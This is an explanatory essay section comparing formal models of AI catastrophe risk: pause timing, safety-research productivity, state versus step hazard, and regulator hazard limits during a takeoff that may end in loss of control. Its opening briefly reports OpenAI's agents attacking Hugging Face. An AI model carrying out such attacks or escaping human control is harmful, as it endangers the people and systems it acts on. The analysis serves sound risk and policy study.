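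Widespread harm hasn't followed so far. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls cover only a few months, may miss attacks on companies, and predate the Firefox experiment.

Wider access can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

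Forethought weakly expects wider access before a takeoff to be good overall. AI could help more people develop biological weapons, but it could also strengthen defenses against them and help governments make better decisions. The balance probably differs by field. Software developers can sometimes send a fix to millions of users in days, whereas stockpiling vaccines or improving ventilation takes years and depends on public money.

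A pause could help defenders catch up with attackers. If the strongest models stopped improving and open-weight models caught up six months later, attackers would have better tools than before, but those tools would then stay roughly the same while hospitals and software companies repaired their systems. If the strongest models keep improving, defenders have to start again with each generation. The benefit would last only while the limits also covered open-weight developers, who could otherwise build models stronger than those of the closed companies that had stopped.

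Security teams could measure whether this works by comparing how long it takes for an open-weight model to have each new hacking ability with how long it takes for most vulnerable systems to have the relevant fix. As long as the fixes take longer, each new generation of models exposes more systems, and a slower pace would reduce the risk. If fixes regularly arrived first, wider access would be a much weaker reason to fear a late AGI.

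## Formal models of risk and preparation time

Several researchers have built mathematical models that weigh the benefits of a later AGI against its dangers by expressing both in the same units. The inputs are mostly guesses, so the models can't establish how dangerous AI is, but anyone can change a guess and see how much the answer changes.

### Waiting while other dangers accumulate

The simplest model is in McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He guessed that a superintelligence built at that time would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the chance by about one percentage point. Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other existential dangers that an aligned superintelligence could protect them from.

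For the other dangers, McAleese used estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He separated state risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them, from step risks, which come from a single event such as the creation of a new technology. State risks total about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of alignment research would remove. He thought that if they were the only other danger, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. Step risks other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, total about 8 percent over the century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI.

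McAleese left the question partly open because those two totals are similar. If other technologies turned out to be more dangerous than AI, hurrying might lower the total risk. His figures support delay more clearly than this suggests, because the comparison depends on how fast each risk changes. Spread over a century, 8 percent is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the yearly gain from alignment research. Even if a delay exposed people to the whole 8 percent at once, roughly eight years of alignment progress would make up for it.

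Damon Binder turned the comparison of rates into a general rule in 2021. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let μ be the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes, and let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence now causes one. The chance of surviving *t* years of waiting and then the launch is

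e^(−μ*t*) × (1 − *p*).

One more year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion of about μ. It raises the second by the yearly fall in *p* divided by 1 − *p*. Waiting therefore pays as long as

(yearly fall in *p*) / (1 − *p*) > μ.

With McAleese's starting figures, the left side is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2 percent a year. The right side is about 0.09 percent a year if the other step risks are spread evenly over the century. The left side is more than 20 times the right, which favors waiting.

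### Whose deaths count

Bostrom uses nearly the same rule with a different background hazard. Since he counts only people now alive, he replaces the small yearly chance that humanity ends with the much larger yearly chance that a given person dies. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which makes that chance 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

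If the only options were to launch today or never, a person who wanted to maximize their expected lifespan would accept any risk below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 certain years. If waiting is possible, the decision also depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose the risk falls continuously at a yearly rate *r*. Binder's rule then implies launching once the risk is down to μ / (μ + *r*). Bostrom's formula gives (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of death before superintelligence arrives and *m*₁ is the yearly chance afterward. If *m*₁ were zero, the two formulas would be identical, with *m*₀ in place of μ.

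The table applies both formulas to an AI that would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if somebody launched it today.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait if only threats to humanity count (0.09% a year) | Best wait if the deaths of living people count (2.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 years | None |
| 5% | 66 years | 9 years |
| 10% | 39 years | 9 years |
| 20% | 22 years | 7 years |
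| 50% | 9 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 3 years | 2 years |

The first row roughly matches the pace at which McAleese expected risk to fall at first. In that row, two people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree about whether to launch immediately or wait more than a century, depending on whose deaths they count. When safety improves very quickly, both want to launch within a few years.

Bostrom's result also depends on how much people value the distant future. If they discount later years at 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 and 40 count as about 18, so the highest risk they should accept in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. He found that discounting usually lengthens the best wait, but shortens it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

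### A pause in two phases

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before AGI is possible, which he calls Phase 1, from any deliberate pause after that, Phase 2. Safety work makes moderate progress in Phase 1. It speeds up at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can finally study the real system, and then slows in stages:

- Phase 2a lasts weeks to months, with very rapid progress.
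- Phase 2b lasts about a year, with fast progress.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, at about the Phase 1 rate.
- Phase 2d lasts indefinitely, with very slow progress.

An invented example shows why the best pause tends to be short. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when AGI first becomes possible. The last column gives the level below which, by the formula above, waiting longer would harm living people more than it helps them.

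| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end | Waiting stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 90% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| 2b | 1 year | 70% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 2c | 5 years | 10% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| 2d | Indefinite | 2% | Falls slowly | 54% |

At the end of Phase 2b the risk is 3.4 percent, which would justify waiting longer if safety kept improving at the same pace. But progress then slows to 10 percent a year, which is too slow to justify waiting longer, so the best pause is 15 months. Someone who counted only threats to humanity would also wait through all of Phase 2c, for a pause of more than six years. In most of the cases Bostrom calculated, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

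He checked how much the best pause depends on the death rate. If ordinary mortality fell to the level he expects after superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains still come early and people discount the future. With a lower discount rate and a high initial risk, it would become much longer. If near-AGI systems doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, it would shorten somewhat. When people can also choose the length of Phase 1, they often do best to hurry through it to reach the fast phases sooner.

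Bostrom also models a case where researchers can test the system during the pause. They start out considering risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64. Researchers who can test should therefore plan to launch when the evidence is good enough instead of setting a date in advance. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

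A short timeline makes AI riskier in this model because it shortens Phase 1. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year in Phase 1, AGI that becomes possible seven years later starts with about 30 percent less risk. But the model assumes that AI does no harm before launch, apart from any change in the general death rate. The model also leaves out rivals who might launch first, so a leader can pause indefinitely.

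### Following the hazard through a takeoff

Systems can do harm while companies are still building them, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, followed the danger month by month through a takeoff, from the automated coder to AI that dominates top human experts. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control, two figures that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's illustration of a risk cap. At any moment, the hazard per month is

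[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*F*′] e^(−*S*).

*F* is capability, which rises from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff, and *F*′ is how fast it rises. State hazard, *h*(*F*), is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. Step hazard, *k*(*F*), is the danger of each unit of new capability, whether the company gains it quickly or slowly. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves both.

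The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff. A 75 percent probability corresponds to *H* = 1.386. Without any safety knowledge, a slower takeoff would be more dangerous, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so slowing down helps only if people learn something useful about safety in the extra time.

Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, partly because the takeoff accelerates. Computing power grows eightfold in 18 months, and Gan assumes that research speeds up with its square root, which makes it 2.8 times as fast. Better models speed research up a further ten times, so by the end capability is rising 28 times as fast as at the start. Capability takes 15.1 months to get halfway to its final level and less than three to cover the rest.

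The other reason is the assumption that each unit of capability is nine times as dangerous at the end of the takeoff as at the start, which puts three quarters of the total in the second half. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2, which would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if sustained for a month. For most of the first year, an assessor measuring only the current month's hazard would see little cause for alarm.

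### What a year's pause buys

Suppose that the company stops improving its models for 12 months at the start of the takeoff but continues its usual amount of safety research. Computing power also stands still, so the later takeoff is the same as before. In Gan's scenario, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After 12 months, 0.356 of it remains:

1. The takeoff's total hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493.
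2. Keeping the first model in use for the extra year adds 0.018.
3. The new total is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

The 40 percent is an input taken from the AI Futures Project's guess about what safety cases would achieve. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would match that figure. Safety cases would change more than the schedule, so the fitted productivity probably overstates what extra time alone can do.

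If safety research is only half as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, 0.596 of the later hazard remains after the pause. The total is then 0.849, for a probability of about 57 percent. If the research achieves nothing, the pause raises the risk slightly, to nearly 76 percent, because the first model is in use for an extra year. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Length of pause | Research half as productive | As Gan assumes | Twice as productive |
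|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 74% | 72% | 69% |
| 6 months | 66% | 57% | 39% |
| 12 months | 57% | 40% | 17% |

Halving the pause raises the risk by almost the same amount as halving the productivity. The first row matters because Kokotajlo's informal poll suggested that a leading company would give up about one month of its lead. A pause of that length would lower the risk from 75 to 72 percent.

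### Learning first, then replaying

Gan then asked whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both the monthly hazard and delay. The hazard limit is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. The takeoff can therefore last at most 30 months.

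Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Bringing it down takes nearly six halvings, or 4.05 units of knowledge. The minimum learning time is that requirement divided by the fastest possible rate of learning:

ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The 0.236 figure is for a company that spends all its computing power on safety research. Because of diminishing returns, using 20 times the usual share makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. The company needs at least 17.2 months to acquire the knowledge, whatever order it works in. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, this minimum exceeds 30 months and the regulator can't keep both promises.

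The minimum is too optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building better models. Gan's workable plan is to "learn, then replay". For 12 months the company uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't improve its models. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month takeoff with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, leaving none to serve customers for the full 30 months.

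The company keeps both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. The learning year supplies 1.96 units of knowledge and the replay another 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The final model's state hazard alone would require 0.69 units less, but the last steps of the takeoff add an equal amount of step hazard, so the company needs enough extra knowledge to halve the hazard once more. (These 0.69 units are unrelated to the productivity threshold of 0.69.) If research is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2 percent.

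Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss depends on what the regulator can rule out. If research is certain to be at least as productive as assumed, the plan with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of that value, but an 8 percent risk remains.

A hazard limit without a learning period reduces risk much less. Gan simulated a company that goes at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the spare computing power to safety research. This cuts the risk only from 75 to 64.5 percent, because the company spends many months close to the limit. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the limit delays the takeoff by 52 months and raises the risk to 95 percent.

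### When a pause is worth most

Gan's rule for timing a pause resembles Binder's. A month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge it adds, multiplied by all the hazard still to come, is greater than the hazard of keeping the current model in use for that month. At the start of the takeoff, the gain is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the added hazard is 0.002. As the takeoff continues, the gain shrinks because less hazard remains, while the added hazard rises. With the usual amount of safety research, a month's pause is no longer worthwhile from just before month 16.

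This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause, because Gan at first assumes that research on early models is as productive as research on later ones and that everything researchers learn still applies to stronger models. Relaxing either assumption alone hardly changes the best time to start the pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn stops applying, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9. With the company's capability research also shifted to safety during the pause, the risk ends at 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately. Waiting until researchers have something closer to the real system still helps, but on these assumptions it lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

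Waiting also risks letting the hazard pass the regulator's limit before the pause begins, which this average doesn't show. The pause can't undo that. With a limit of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this kind works, whenever it starts. With a limit of 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 work.

### Risk per month and risk per step

Economists disagree about speed partly because they make different assumptions about how risk accumulates. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguish risk that accrues with time (state risk) from risk that accrues with progress (step risk), and Gan uses their accounting. In an invented example, a takeoff has a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.5, and nobody learns anything about safety. Over 18 months the total hazard is 0.86, which gives a 58 percent chance of catastrophe. Over 36 months it is 1.22, which gives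 a 70 percent chance. If all the risk came from steps, the two takeoffs would be equally risky.

According to Bostrom, an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth can raise the chance of long-run survival even if it increases the danger in the near term. The paper described humanity as living through a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens this period, provided that people spend more on safety as they get richer. It would not help if the danger came mainly from the technological advances themselves and alignment research took a fixed number of years.

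In Bostrom's account of the economist Charles Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year, so the total risk builds up with use. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts much more risk, for the same reason as the living people in Bostrom's analysis. Because the yearly risk is constant, the model leaves out safety progress, and the date AGI arrives has no effect on the danger.

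Gan found that if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, like those the AI Futures Project suggested, raise the risk by 5.4 points because they lengthen the takeoff. Under the same assumption, requiring companies to do research with older AIs raises it by 16.8 points, while a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points if computing power keeps growing during the pause. The pause helps because the company uses a fairly harmless model for an extra year, then has more computing power to get through the dangerous levels faster.

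Contrary to Gan's result, people who worry about a compute overhang expect a rush after a pause to be more dangerous. The result assumes that the danger of a step doesn't depend on its speed. If fast steps are worse, for example because people have no time to notice a failure before the next model arrives, the pause could raise the risk. Much of the case against short timelines depends on this link between speed and danger.

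### Where the arrival date enters

The three models with explicit formulas for AI risk include different links between the arrival date and the danger.

| Model | What a later arrival changes | What the calculation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese | More alignment research, but longer exposure to other dangers | Takeoff speed, rivals, and whether outsiders catch mistakes |
| Bostrom | Lower risk when AGI becomes possible, but more ordinary deaths | Catastrophes before launch, rivals, and any effect of the date on the takeoff |
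| Gan | Nothing, since the calculation begins at the automated coder | Safety work before the takeoff, changes in the lead, and what people learn from accidents |

None of these models has separate terms for alignment failing, evaluators missing the failure, and people failing to correct it. Gan's formula uses a single factor for every kind of protection. The models can show that preparation time affects the total risk, but not whether an early date makes several premises more likely together. McAleese also discusses war and spare computing power but doesn't quantify them.

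Gan's formula can include the date of the takeoff if some safety knowledge already exists when the takeoff starts. Suppose that AI can automate coding in 2028 in one world and in 2035 in another, and that the later world has 84 more months of safety research. If each of those months is worth a tenth of a month during the takeoff, the full-speed risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. If each is worth a hundredth, the risk falls only to about 72 percent.

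A later arrival might also shorten the leader's lead. Suppose the leader can pause for 12 months in 2028 but only six in 2035. The risk is then 40 percent in the 2028 world. In the 2035 world, it is 33 percent if a month before the takeoff is worth a tenth of a month during it, and 54 percent if it is worth a hundredth. The two worlds are equally dangerous when a month during the takeoff is worth about 15 months before it.

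All the numbers in these calculations are judgments. McAleese called his 50 percent "very uncertain". Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments and tried other values. Stretching the full-speed takeoff to 36 months leaves the direction of all but one comparison unchanged, but makes the cost to customers much higher. Replacing the 75 percent with 25, 10 or 5 percent, and tightening the hazard limit to match, doesn't change how productive safety research has to be. But nobody has measured that productivity in terms of catastrophe risk, or how many months before takeoff are worth one month during it. In the debate over an early start, the only estimate of that ratio is a forum commenter's guess of about ten, which would make the later arrival slightly safer in this example.
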